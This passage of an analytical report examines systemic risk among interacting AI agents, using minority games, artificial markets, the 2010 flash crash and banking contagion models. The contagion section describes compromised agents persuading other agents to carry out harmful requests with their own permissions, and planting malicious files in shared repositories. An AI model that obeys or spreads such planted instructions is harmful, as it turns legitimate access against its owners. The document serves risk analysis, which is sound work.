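Longer memory helps agents coordinate only up to a point. In the smaller population, the benefit ends at a memory of six rounds. Challet and Zhang saw swings shrink as memory rose from six to eight to ten rounds, and wrote that players with "larger brains", meaning longer memories, coped better with one another. But they had 1,001 agents, for which a memory of ten gives a ratio of only about 1, so their experiment hardly reached the region where extra memory stops helping.

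Agents with a good memory coordinate by reacting to a shared signal, whether or not it is true, rather than by using their memory to predict. Moro describes simulations in which A. Cavagna replaced the real record of winners with random numbers and showed every agent the same false record. The swings were the same size as before.

In the crowded region, agents with memories of five rounds or fewer cannot predict the next winner from the last $m$ winners, because competition has removed every pattern they could exploit. Savit and colleagues call such a market efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can profit from the available information. Yet with a memory of three, the agents waste far more points than they would by flipping coins. The record also still contains some information. In a game where everyone remembered four rounds, an observer who remembered five could find patterns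 that the players had created but could not see.

All this assumes that agents keep the tables they start with. Challet and Zhang instead regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The population improved and the swings shrank when one of the copied tables could mutate, but with perfect copies the population filled up with clones of one successful player and the swings became very large. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* also reports that results change substantially once strategies can evolve. The population of clones most closely resembles a population of AI agents built on one model, and its large swings suggest that selecting the best individual can produce a population that does badly as a whole.

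Moro describes the game as a toy market. When buyers outnumber sellers, the price is high and the sellers, the minority, do well. But the game leaves out the price, and in a rising market traders in the majority can profit as long as others keep buying. Savit and colleagues acknowledge that a widespread belief in rising prices can make prices rise for a time. A model for studying bubbles needs to include self-fulfilling beliefs as well as self-defeating ones.

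### A stock market with learning traders

Arthur, Holland and colleagues built such a model at the Santa Fe Institute and described it in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (1996). Its 25 traders divide their money between a bond that pays a fixed interest rate $r$ and a stock whose dividend varies randomly. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, and each rule applies only in certain conditions. For example, if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend, a rule might forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's total.

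A trader combines the most accurate of the rules that currently apply, and then wants to hold this many shares:

$$x = \frac{E(p' + d') - p(1+r)}{\lambda \sigma^2}$$

Here $p$ is today's price, and $E(p' + d')$ is the trader's forecast of tomorrow's price plus dividend. The numerator is how much more the trader expects to get from a share than from putting the same money in the bond. Traders buy fewer shares if they are more averse to risk (a larger $\lambda$) or less sure of their forecast (a larger variance $\sigma^2$). The market price is the price at which the traders' total demand equals the number of shares that exist. Because the traders' forecasts determine the price, they also affect which forecasts turn out to be accurate.

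The traders update the scores of their rules as results come in. Every so often, a genetic algorithm replaces their worst rules with new ones, made by altering or recombining the rest. This is closer to Holland's idea of adaptation than the bar problem or the minority game, where agents only choose among rules they already have.

Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two rates of exploration, with each run lasting 250,000 periods. The genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average in the slow version and every 250 in the fast version, which they call "medium". They also changed two other learning settings between the versions, but they report that changing this rate alone gives materially the same results.

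Slow learning produced a nearly textbook market. The price stayed close to the risk-adjusted value that fully rational traders with identical expectations would have set. Trend-following rules died out, and there was little trading. With fast learning, small bubbles and crashes appeared, and large price moves came in clusters, as they do in real markets. Trading volume was about 3.2 times as high as with slow learning. Trend-following rules spread until about period 150,000 and then persisted. They showed no sign of disappearing in informal runs of a million periods.

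When traders learn slowly, nearly everyone's forecast is close to the textbook one when a trader tries an unusual belief. The others set the price, so the unusual forecast turns out wrong and the trader drops it. When traders learn quickly, several unusual beliefs can be in use at the same time and support one another. Suppose a few traders treat a rising price as a sign that it will rise further. They buy after a rise, which pushes the price up, and their rules score well. A bubble can form this way without anyone planning it or being irrational, because trend-following is profitable while enough others are doing it.

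Fast learning changed the timing of price moves and made extreme ones somewhat more common, but the overall spread of returns was almost the same (2.1007 with fast learning and 2.1002 with slow). The two price series look alike on a chart, and Arthur and colleagues had to double the gap between them to make the bubbles easy to see. They describe the faster rate as more realistic, although they don't match the model's periods to days of real trading. *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999) reports that the model reproduces several familiar features of real markets, which is encouraging but does not prove that real markets have those features for the same reason.

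How fast AI agents learn matters separately from how fast they trade. In the Santa Fe market, the same 25 traders moved from one pattern to the other because they revised their ideas more often. This gives some reason to expect more self-confirming beliefs if AI agents revise their strategies much faster than people do. But an agent with fixed parameters and no lasting notes may hardly revise its strategy at all.

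### When the agents are language models

Agents built on copies of the same language model all start with the same parameters, learned from a huge body of text, rather than with a random handful of rules. The copies can still differ in their instructions, in what they have read during a task, and in their wording, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Without those differences, a hundred copies deciding whether to visit the bar would all follow the same rule.

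Randomness in their answers could help copies of the same AI model. In the minority game, coin flippers do much better than a crowd of short-memory learners, so copies whose answers vary enough would avoid the worst swings even if they did not reason well. More careful reasoning might even hurt if it led every copy to the same answer. These are inferences from simple models, and it is hard to say in general how much copies of an AI model vary or how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

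In other situations, agents do better by acting alike. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied one such situation in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), using populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents. The agents played the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to share a word. In each round, two randomly paired agents pick a name, such as a letter, from the same list. They gain points if their names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent has a record of only its own recent meetings and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group. Because matches earn points, a name that becomes slightly more common also becomes slightly more rewarding to pick.

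The agents settled on shared conventions without anyone coordinating them. The populations favoured some names over others even when individual agents, tested without any history, showed no preference. The researchers call this collective bias. It could arise, for example, if an agent chooses evenly between two names at first but leans slightly towards one after a failed match. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this lean, but over many meetings the lean could determine which convention wins. Developers who test agents only one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears once the agents interact.

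Ashery and colleagues also planted committed agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole population abandoned its convention for theirs. A small minority could be enough, and the results matched theoretical predictions and experiments on people.

Critics answered that such behaviour is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", because the models' training data probably included descriptions of similar experiments, which the models might be repeating. They also thought the rules of the naming game built in part of the result. An agent whose name has just matched discards its alternatives, so it has only that name to pick next.

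In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the game and point to the collective bias and the tipping points. The reply is convincing about the rule. The rule explains why two agents who have just agreed will stick to their name, but not which name will win over other agents who may have agreed on something else. Collective bias is also hard to explain as recitation, because an agent would not learn which letter to prefer from reading that groups form conventions. The tipping points are weaker evidence, because we would expect a close match with experiments on people if the models had absorbed the results of those experiments.

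Simulated markets of language models have a similar weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade a stock through an order book. He instructed some to act as value investors, who buy what looks cheap, some as momentum traders, who follow the trend, and some as market makers, who offer to both buy and sell. The models kept to their roles. Prices moved towards the stock's underlying value in some conditions and formed bubbles in others.

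The simulation partly resembles the Santa Fe market. In the Santa Fe market, trend-following appeared and survived because it was profitable, among agents that could have dropped it. A language model instructed to be a momentum trader follows trends because someone told it to. The simulation can still show what happens when such traders trade with each other, and it shows that the wording of instructions can make many agents trade alike. But it doesn't establish whether language models without such instructions would discover trend-following, or give it up when it stopped being profitable.

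The simulated social network mentioned earlier, where echo chambers formed, gave its agents more freedom. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* attributes the experiments to Larooij and Törnberg and notes that the network had no human users or recommendation engine. The agents' own choices of what to read and repeat were enough to produce echo chambers, which people often blame on recommendation algorithms when they appear on real platforms. The result doesn't show that those algorithms are harmless, and the agents may have picked up human habits from the human arguments they were trained on.

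### Sorting the patterns

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* uses Fromm's taxonomy to classify collective patterns by how the behaviour of the whole system feeds back to its parts.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | A mechanical clock, waves on water |
| IIa | Reinforcing and damping, in balance | Language models retrained on web text that people have corrected |
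| IIb | Only reinforcing or only damping | A nuclear chain reaction, or models retrained on unchecked web text |
| IIIa | Many loops, reinforcing in the short run and damping in the long run | The evolution of camouflage |
| IIIb | Many loops, with a change in the environment that lets a new group take over | Mammals after the dinosaurs |
| IV | Many levels, producing entirely new systems | Life, culture |

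The study describes type IIb as a likely source of systemic risk. It sets type IV aside on the grounds that no population of AI agents is known to have produced it.

Echo chambers fit the scheme well. Posts that please a group attract more posts like them, which is short-term reinforcement, and corrections from outside should damp this in the long run. If the corrections never get through, only the reinforcement remains, which is type IIb. The Santa Fe market with fast-learning agents looks like type IIIa, because buying into a trend works until the price is so far from the stock's value that the trend breaks.

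The bar is harder to place in the taxonomy. All its feedback is damping, because a forecast becomes wrong when too many people act on it. By the taxonomy's definition, that makes the bar type IIb and unstable. Attendance is unstable when everyone uses the same rule, but with varied rules it stays around 60. The mismatch is clearer in the minority game, where agents with a memory of three produce much larger swings than coin flippers and agents with a memory of five produce smaller ones, even though both face the same feedback. The naming game's feedback is reinforcing, which should also make it unstable, yet it usually ends in a steady convention because once everyone agrees there is nothing left to reinforce.

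The taxonomy therefore helps more with identifying which feedback loops to look for than with predicting whether a population will be stable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* assumes that similar structures produce similar emergent effects and so similar risks. The simple models support this only if "structure" includes how much the agents differ and how quickly they learn, as well as who influences whom. A market and a population of AI agents could have identical feedback loops and still behave differently because the agents in one vary more or learn faster.

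In the minority game, a single ratio captures the relevant variety. An equivalent for deployed AI agents would be much harder to work out, because it would first require deciding when two agents' strategies count as different. Two agents with different names, owners and instructions may still respond alike if they run on the same model.

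## Feedback loops faster than human reaction

Trend-following took many thousands of periods to spread through the Santa Fe market, but a real market can crash and recover before anyone works out what is happening. American markets did this in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in about four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. The crash is a warning about AI agents that act faster than people can follow.

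### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, the mutual fund group Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reports that the group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day because heavy volume often means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

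*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every regular E-mini trade during market hours that day and on the three days before. It classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as High Frequency Traders because they traded constantly but never held much for long. These accounts made up 29% of the day's volume, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower intermediaries, or Market Makers, never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order for 75,000. The Market Makers kept what they had bought early in the price decline until after trading stopped, but the fast traders soon began to resell their contracts, often to one another. CFTC and SEC staff found that in the 14 seconds before trading stopped, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. All of these trades counted toward the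 volume that the selling program used to set its pace.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis. At the same time, they sold the matching shares, or a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and the price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

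At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to act if a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could execute. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price. The E-mini steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

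The pause covered only the E-mini, and some of the most extreme prices came after it. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

### What is still in dispute

One disagreement is about how much the fast traders contributed to the crash. An early version of the paper by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The more cautious published version reports that the relationship between fast traders' holdings and prices did not change detectably while prices fell, although the same relationship for Market Makers did.

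The fast traders could still have worsened the crash by behaving as usual, because their usual trading follows the price. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of aggressive selling (selling that takes up an existing buy order) overall, but 55% just before the price ticked down. Such selling does little harm on a normal day but could deepen a fall when few buyers are left. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. The finding that their behaviour did not change is also fairly weak evidence, since the fall lasted only thirteen minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues also had records of trades but not of orders that never executed, so they could not see liquidity disappear as traders withdrew their offers.

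The US government later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, for part of the crash. He had been spoofing, or misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders that day made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the order book, and he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in it. Investigators had missed this in their 2010 report. James Moser, who oversaw the report as the CFTC's acting chief economist, said they had the whole order book but did not look for spoofing (Treasury & Risk, 2015).

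Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the whole order book to the millisecond. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because his orders sat several price steps away from the best offer, and imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relationship with later prices. They think the original explanation, a large sale in an unsettled market, is sufficient. Sarao also cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, which supports their view. He may still have scared off some buyers earlier, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were reacting to orders deep in the book.

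Others stress the links between markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, report "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left a large seller dependent on buyers in one market. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. This is compatible with the official account, because a big order does more damage when buyers elsewhere can't reach it.

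The five-second pause may not have ended the crash, either. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the pause may have helped to clear up the delays. It is hard to say which remedy worked, because there was only one crash and the two came seconds apart.

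### How many events one event sets off

Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been near a critical point, where any of millions of small actions could have started the slide. The mathematics of self-exciting events makes this idea more precise. Seismologists used it first, because an earthquake makes further earthquakes more likely for a while. In a Hawkes process, the standard model, events arrive at the rate

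$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

where $\mu$ is the rate of events caused from outside, such as trades prompted by news, and $\phi(t - t_i)$ is the extra rate at time $t$ due to an earlier event at time $t_i$. The total area under $\phi$ is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

An outside event directly triggers $n$ others on average. Each of those triggers $n$ more, which adds $n^2$, and so on. If $n$ is below 1, the average total, including the first event, is

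$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

| Branching ratio $n$ | Average total from one outside event | Share of all events triggered by earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

The total rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising $n$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an event, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. At $n = 1$ the average total is infinite, and above 1 a single event can set off a chain that never ends. Individual chains vary enormously around these averages. Even at 0.99, more than a third of outside events trigger nothing, if the number triggered follows the usual Poisson distribution.

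Waddell & Reed's selling program gives a rough illustration. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands $k$ times within a minute. The program would respond by selling $0.09k$ more contracts in the next minute, giving the loop a branching ratio of $0.09k$. If contracts change hands five times, the ratio is 0.45 and the loop fades quickly. If they change hands twelve times, the ratio is 1.08 and sales grow until the order is complete or someone stops the program. The difference comes from the other traders' behaviour, since the program follows the same rule in both cases.

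The formula for the total does not include speed, so a loop with a ratio of 0.5 produces two events on average whether each round takes a millisecond or a week. The length of each round determines how soon the events happen, and so whether a person can intervene. If each round takes 10 milliseconds, 100 rounds pass in one second, by which time someone watching the screen has barely noticed the first event. With $n = 0.99$, about 63 of the expected 100 events have happened by then. With $n = 1.05$, the hundredth round alone contains about 130 events on average.

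### Are markets always near the edge?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the branching ratio of the E-mini. They counted each change in the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, as one event, and fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The share of price changes triggered by earlier ones rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007. In the table's terms, the average total from one outside event rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3. They thought computerised trading caused the rise.

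Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They used two-month periods and allowed an event's influence to fade very slowly, whereas Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that it fades quickly. To explain the disagreement, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which the ratio was fixed at 1 but traders' reactions sped up over the years. When they analysed the simulated data in short windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done, the method wrongly gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily. A 30-minute window misses slow reactions, so the estimate rose as more reactions became fast enough to fit inside it.

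This is a strong reply, but estimating the ratio over long periods can produce the opposite error. Filimonov and Sornette's later paper, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), shows that events which never trigger one another can appear to have a ratio near 1 if their underlying rate changes during the period. Two months of trading may well include such changes, such as a shift from calm to crisis. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) adds that the finding of $n = 1$ holds only if markets follow the Hawkes model exactly, which they probably don't.

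So the long-run ratio remains uncertain, but both sides agree that reactions within half an hour became more important. Hardiman and colleagues also found that the shortest reaction times shrank exponentially, at roughly the rate that computing speed grew. This acceleration may matter more than the exact value of $n$ to anyone hoping to intervene by hand.

A ratio near 1 would not mean that a crash is imminent, because the model counts a tiny rise and a large fall as one event each, and a hundred small changes may cancel out. A "triggered" event is also not always one trader's reaction to another. Filimonov and Sornette note that a trader who splits a large order into pieces also produces a cluster of events, all of which come from a single decision.

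The same doubt applies to the many smaller price jumps that happen too fast for people to react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They included only jumps in which the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she is in trouble. They attributed the jumps to crowds of competing algorithms. But one large buy order filled at successively higher prices in a thin order book would also produce a run of rising prices, without any feedback, so the count is better evidence of the jumps' speed than of feedback loops.

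### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People can also fail to stop a slower malfunction in time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, had new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming customer orders activated an obsolete function. It was designed to send smaller orders to the market until the customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that made it stop. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

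Knight had lost a negative feedback, the signal that an order was complete, so each customer order set off about 19,000 trades. Those trades did not set off others inside the firm, so this was not a chain reaction in the branching sense. Knight's staff had plenty of time to react, but they suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those as well. The time a person needs to step in therefore includes the time to find the cause, which can take far longer than noticing that something is wrong.

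### AI agents outside finance

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to start trading with one another on a large scale. They call the resulting linked digital markets a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much events in it and in the human economy affect each other. A fully sealed economy would be safe but useless. They expect a very permeable one to emerge by accident unless people design something else. No single company or government could change that alone, because permeability depends on what everyone connects.

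Tomašev and colleagues' main example of speed is high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room on the same night. The assistants bargain until one gives up the room in return for payment in an agent currency, which it can spend on its owner's more urgent requests. If faster bargaining gets better deals, everyone will want a faster assistant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a flash crash in a permeable agent economy could then spread to the real economy.

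The evidence for this warning comes from share trading rather than from a crash among AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues also simplify the history when they cite Kirilenko and colleagues to support the claim that automated trading algorithms triggered the 2010 collapse. If the official account is right, the mutual fund's selling program did trigger it, but Kirilenko and colleagues did not find that the fast traders started the crash.

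Bargaining is also a poor example of a loop that grows. When two assistants haggle over a room, each offer leads to at most one counter-offer, so the exchange can be long but does not multiply. It would resemble a market crash only if one bargain upset several others. For example, a traveller's assistant that loses the room might cancel a flight, a dinner and a hire car, and the agents handling those might respond by changing their prices for everybody. This happens easily in a stock market because all traders react to the same price. Many agents' tasks have no such common signal. An agent that summarises a report for its owner may trigger no further actions, in which case its branching ratio would be near zero.

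Agents built on language models also usually take seconds or minutes over each step. At 30 seconds a round, 100 rounds take 50 minutes rather than one second. If the ratio is just below 1, a person has a good chance of noticing and stopping the loop before most of it has happened. A high ratio removes much of this advantage. If three assistants share an email thread and each answers every message from the other two, each message draws two replies, so $n = 2$. At this pace, the tenth round contains 1,024 messages and ends after five minutes. Assistants that read the whole thread and reply once would keep the ratio much lower, so a small design choice matters more here than the speed of the model. An agent can also spend several minutes writing a program that then acts in milliseconds, so its own slowness offers little protection in that case.

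Permeability can spread a crash and may also limit it. In 2010 arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares, the kind of spillover that Tomašev and colleagues fear. But they were also buying E-minis when few others would, and if Menkveld and Yueshen are right, prices collapsed partly because the links between the markets failed. Sealing off an agent economy would protect outsiders from its crashes but might make the crashes inside it worse. That may still be worthwhile if little of value depends on the agent economy, but it becomes less so as people move more of their bookings, purchases and savings into it.

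Finding out whether deployed agents form strong loops requires measurement. The simulated social network and the naming game show that language-model agents can reinforce one another's behaviour, but neither provides a branching ratio for deployed agents. Estimating one would require time-stamped records of agents' actions across many companies, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for a single exchange. Filimonov and Sornette's warning about changing rates would be especially relevant to such an estimate. If a thousand agents built on one model all retry a payment when a bank's website fails, their actions will cluster in time and look like a chain reaction, even though no agent has responded to any other.

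## Shared models and the spread of failure

When a thousand agents retry a payment because a bank's website has failed, this is a common shock rather than contagion, since no agent passed the failure to another. The partitions that Sanyal and colleagues propose mainly limit contagion, while using different models mainly limits the damage from common shocks. Moving half of the agents to another model protects that half from a flaw in the first model, but a malicious message that works on both models can still spread between the two halves.

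### Averages that do not average out

A large group is usually steadier than any one member because individual misfortunes cancel out. Correlation limits how far this goes. Suppose each of $N$ agents has a loss with variance $s^2$ (a measure of spread), and every pair of losses has correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the total loss is the sum of $N$ variances, each $s^2$, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average loss:

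$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table gives the variance of the average loss as a multiple of $s^2$.

| Agents $N$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 0.7003 |

If agents' results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average result of a thousand agents varies about as much as the average of 3.3 independent ones, and using a million agents would hardly reduce that variation.

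Correlation changes how failures are spread over time, but not their average number. If each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day. When the agents fail independently, roughly ten fail on most days and almost never more than 25. Perfectly correlated agents all work on 99 days out of 100 and all fail on the other. A hospital can plan for ten failures a day much more easily than for a day when every agent fails.

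Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they argue that when agents share a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many products depend), adding more agents cannot reduce risk below a certain level. Their paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary, gives only their personal views, and uses illustrative parameters rather than estimates.

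In their example, a common shock occurs in 3% of periods and causes every agent a loss of one unit. Each agent's independent faults add an average loss of 0.15, so the long-run average loss is 0.18. They also look at the worst 5% of periods, as bank supervisors often do. In a very large population, the shock occurs in 60% of those periods, so the average loss in them is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.15 = 0.75$. Without the common shock, the average loss in the worst 5% of periods would fall towards 0.15 as the population grew.

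Nagaraj and Lee simulated up to 2,048 agents and got 0.752. This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real agents, because they assumed that the shock exists and chose its size. No one yet knows how often a fault in a widely used model would harm most of its users at once, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem.

### One onward failure per failure

Contagion depends on the branching ratio, applied here to failures instead of trades. Suppose a compromised agent can reach ten others through shared passwords or tools, and compromises each with probability 0.07. The branching ratio is $10 \times 0.07 = 0.7$. Because this is below 1, chains of failures die out, and an average of $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3, agents fail, including the first.

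Above 1, a chain can grow until it starts to run out of unaffected agents. In a large population with random connections, the share $S$ that a big outbreak eventually reaches satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

where $\beta$ is the branching ratio. An agent escapes only if none of the affected agents passes the failure to it. The average number that would do so is $\beta S$, and the chance of none is $e^{-\beta S}$, which must equal the unaffected share, $1-S$.

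Failures can spread through a second channel when agents read one another's messages. A compromised agent can send another agent a plausible request, which the recipient then carries out with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose each compromised agent can write to five others and persuades each with probability 0.08. The branching ratio is then $5 \times 0.08 = 0.4$ for persuasion and 0.7 for the first channel, so neither could sustain an outbreak by itself. Together they give $0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$, which is above the threshold. By the formula, a big outbreak would then reach about 18% of the agents. Most failures would still die out, because the chance that a single compromised agent starts a big outbreak is also about 18%. Nagaraj and Lee consider a slightly stronger case, with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, in which the outbreak reaches 31%.

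The two ratios can be added only if an agent persuaded to do something harmful can then spread the failure through both channels. If it can only pass on the persuasive message, an outbreak is possible only when the larger ratio exceeds 1. With ratios of 0.7 and 0.4, no outbreak is possible, and a technical compromise affects about 5.6 agents on average. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, but think persuaded agents will usually spread the failure through both channels where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read. This seems right for a shared code repository, where a persuaded agent may add a malicious file that others run, but it is less convincing for an agent that makes a single bad payment.

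Partitions help limit contagion if they cover both channels. With a branching ratio of 2, a big outbreak reaches about 80% of a connected population. If an operator has split the agents into eight isolated groups and the failure starts in one of them, the outbreak reaches only 10% of the population. Agents on separate networks are not isolated if they can still email one another, and an attacker who can enter all eight groups also defeats the partition.

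Sharing a model can worsen contagion as well as cause common shocks, because an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the next. Using different models should lower the 0.07 in the example. It may do less to lower the 0.08, since whether a request is persuasive depends more on the task than on the software, though Nagaraj and Lee treat this as an open empirical question. Even technical differences may protect less than they appear to, because models with similar architectures can be vulnerable to the same attack, as Kolt and colleagues note.

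### Safer banks in a riskier system

After the 2008 crisis, researchers studied both routes to joint failure in banking. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane, a Bank of England official, and May, an ecologist, used deliberately simple models based on food webs and epidemics. The value of this ecological analogy for policy is disputed. Haldane and May observed that before the crisis, financial firms had adopted increasingly elaborate instruments to improve their own returns at seemingly little risk, while almost nobody considered the effect on the whole system.

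*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) showed how banks that each act prudently can still endanger the system. A simplified example has two banks and two kinds of asset. In a given year, each asset has an 80% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing 8% of its value, and a 10% chance of losing 16%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its assets.

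| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Each bank holds half of each | 3% | 3% |

A diversified bank survives a 16% loss on one asset if the other loses nothing, so each bank is much safer. But because the banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together, and the chance of a double failure has tripled. In this example, diversification increases the expected damage to society only if two failures at once do more than nine times as much damage as one. Beale and colleagues proposed that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

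Firms that choose AI models face a version of this conflict. Each firm has good reason to buy the most accurate model, but if they all buy it, they share its mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the problem. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

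*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that more connections between banks limit contagion when a shock is small but spread it when the shock is large. Suppose a bank fails owing $10 million to other banks, each of which has $2 million of capital. If it owes everything to one lender, that lender fails. If it owes $1 million to each of ten lenders, all ten survive. But if it owes the ten lenders $30 million in total, each loses $3 million and they all fail. Had it owed the $30 million to a single lender with no other ties, only that lender would have failed.

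This may explain why other models seem to give conflicting results on whether more links between banks help. In *Mapping Systemic Risk*, Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2015) calculate a minimum number of creditors per bank. Below that number, one bank's trouble can spread through the whole network, so more links help. In the simulations of *Bankruptcy Cascades in Interbank Markets*, more links produced larger cascades. Higher reserve requirements made those cascades smaller but also reduced lending to companies.

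*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* shows that banking also has a threshold at 1. If all banks have lent the same multiple of their capital to one another, the system becomes unstable when that multiple exceeds 1. Losses of value at some banks then cause proportionally larger losses at their lenders. This resembles agent contagion, in which each round of damage also causes more damage than the last.

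The benefit of dense connections, however, does not carry over easily from banks to AI agents. Ten lenders that split a $10 million loss evenly lose $1 million each, but ten agents that receive a malicious instruction each receive all of it. Information can be copied in full, so adding recipients does not reduce the harm to each. Banks also have capital to absorb losses, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent.

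Connections may still help agents by letting them correct one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small language model debated questions with two possible answers. When nine were honest and the researchers had told one to promote wrong answers, the group was right 74% of the time, against 70% for a single copy alone. When nine were dishonest and one was honest, accuracy fell to 44%, worse than guessing. As in banking, connections helped when the disturbance was small and did damage when it was large, but the agents were correcting errors, whereas connected banks divide losses.

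### How alike are language models' mistakes?

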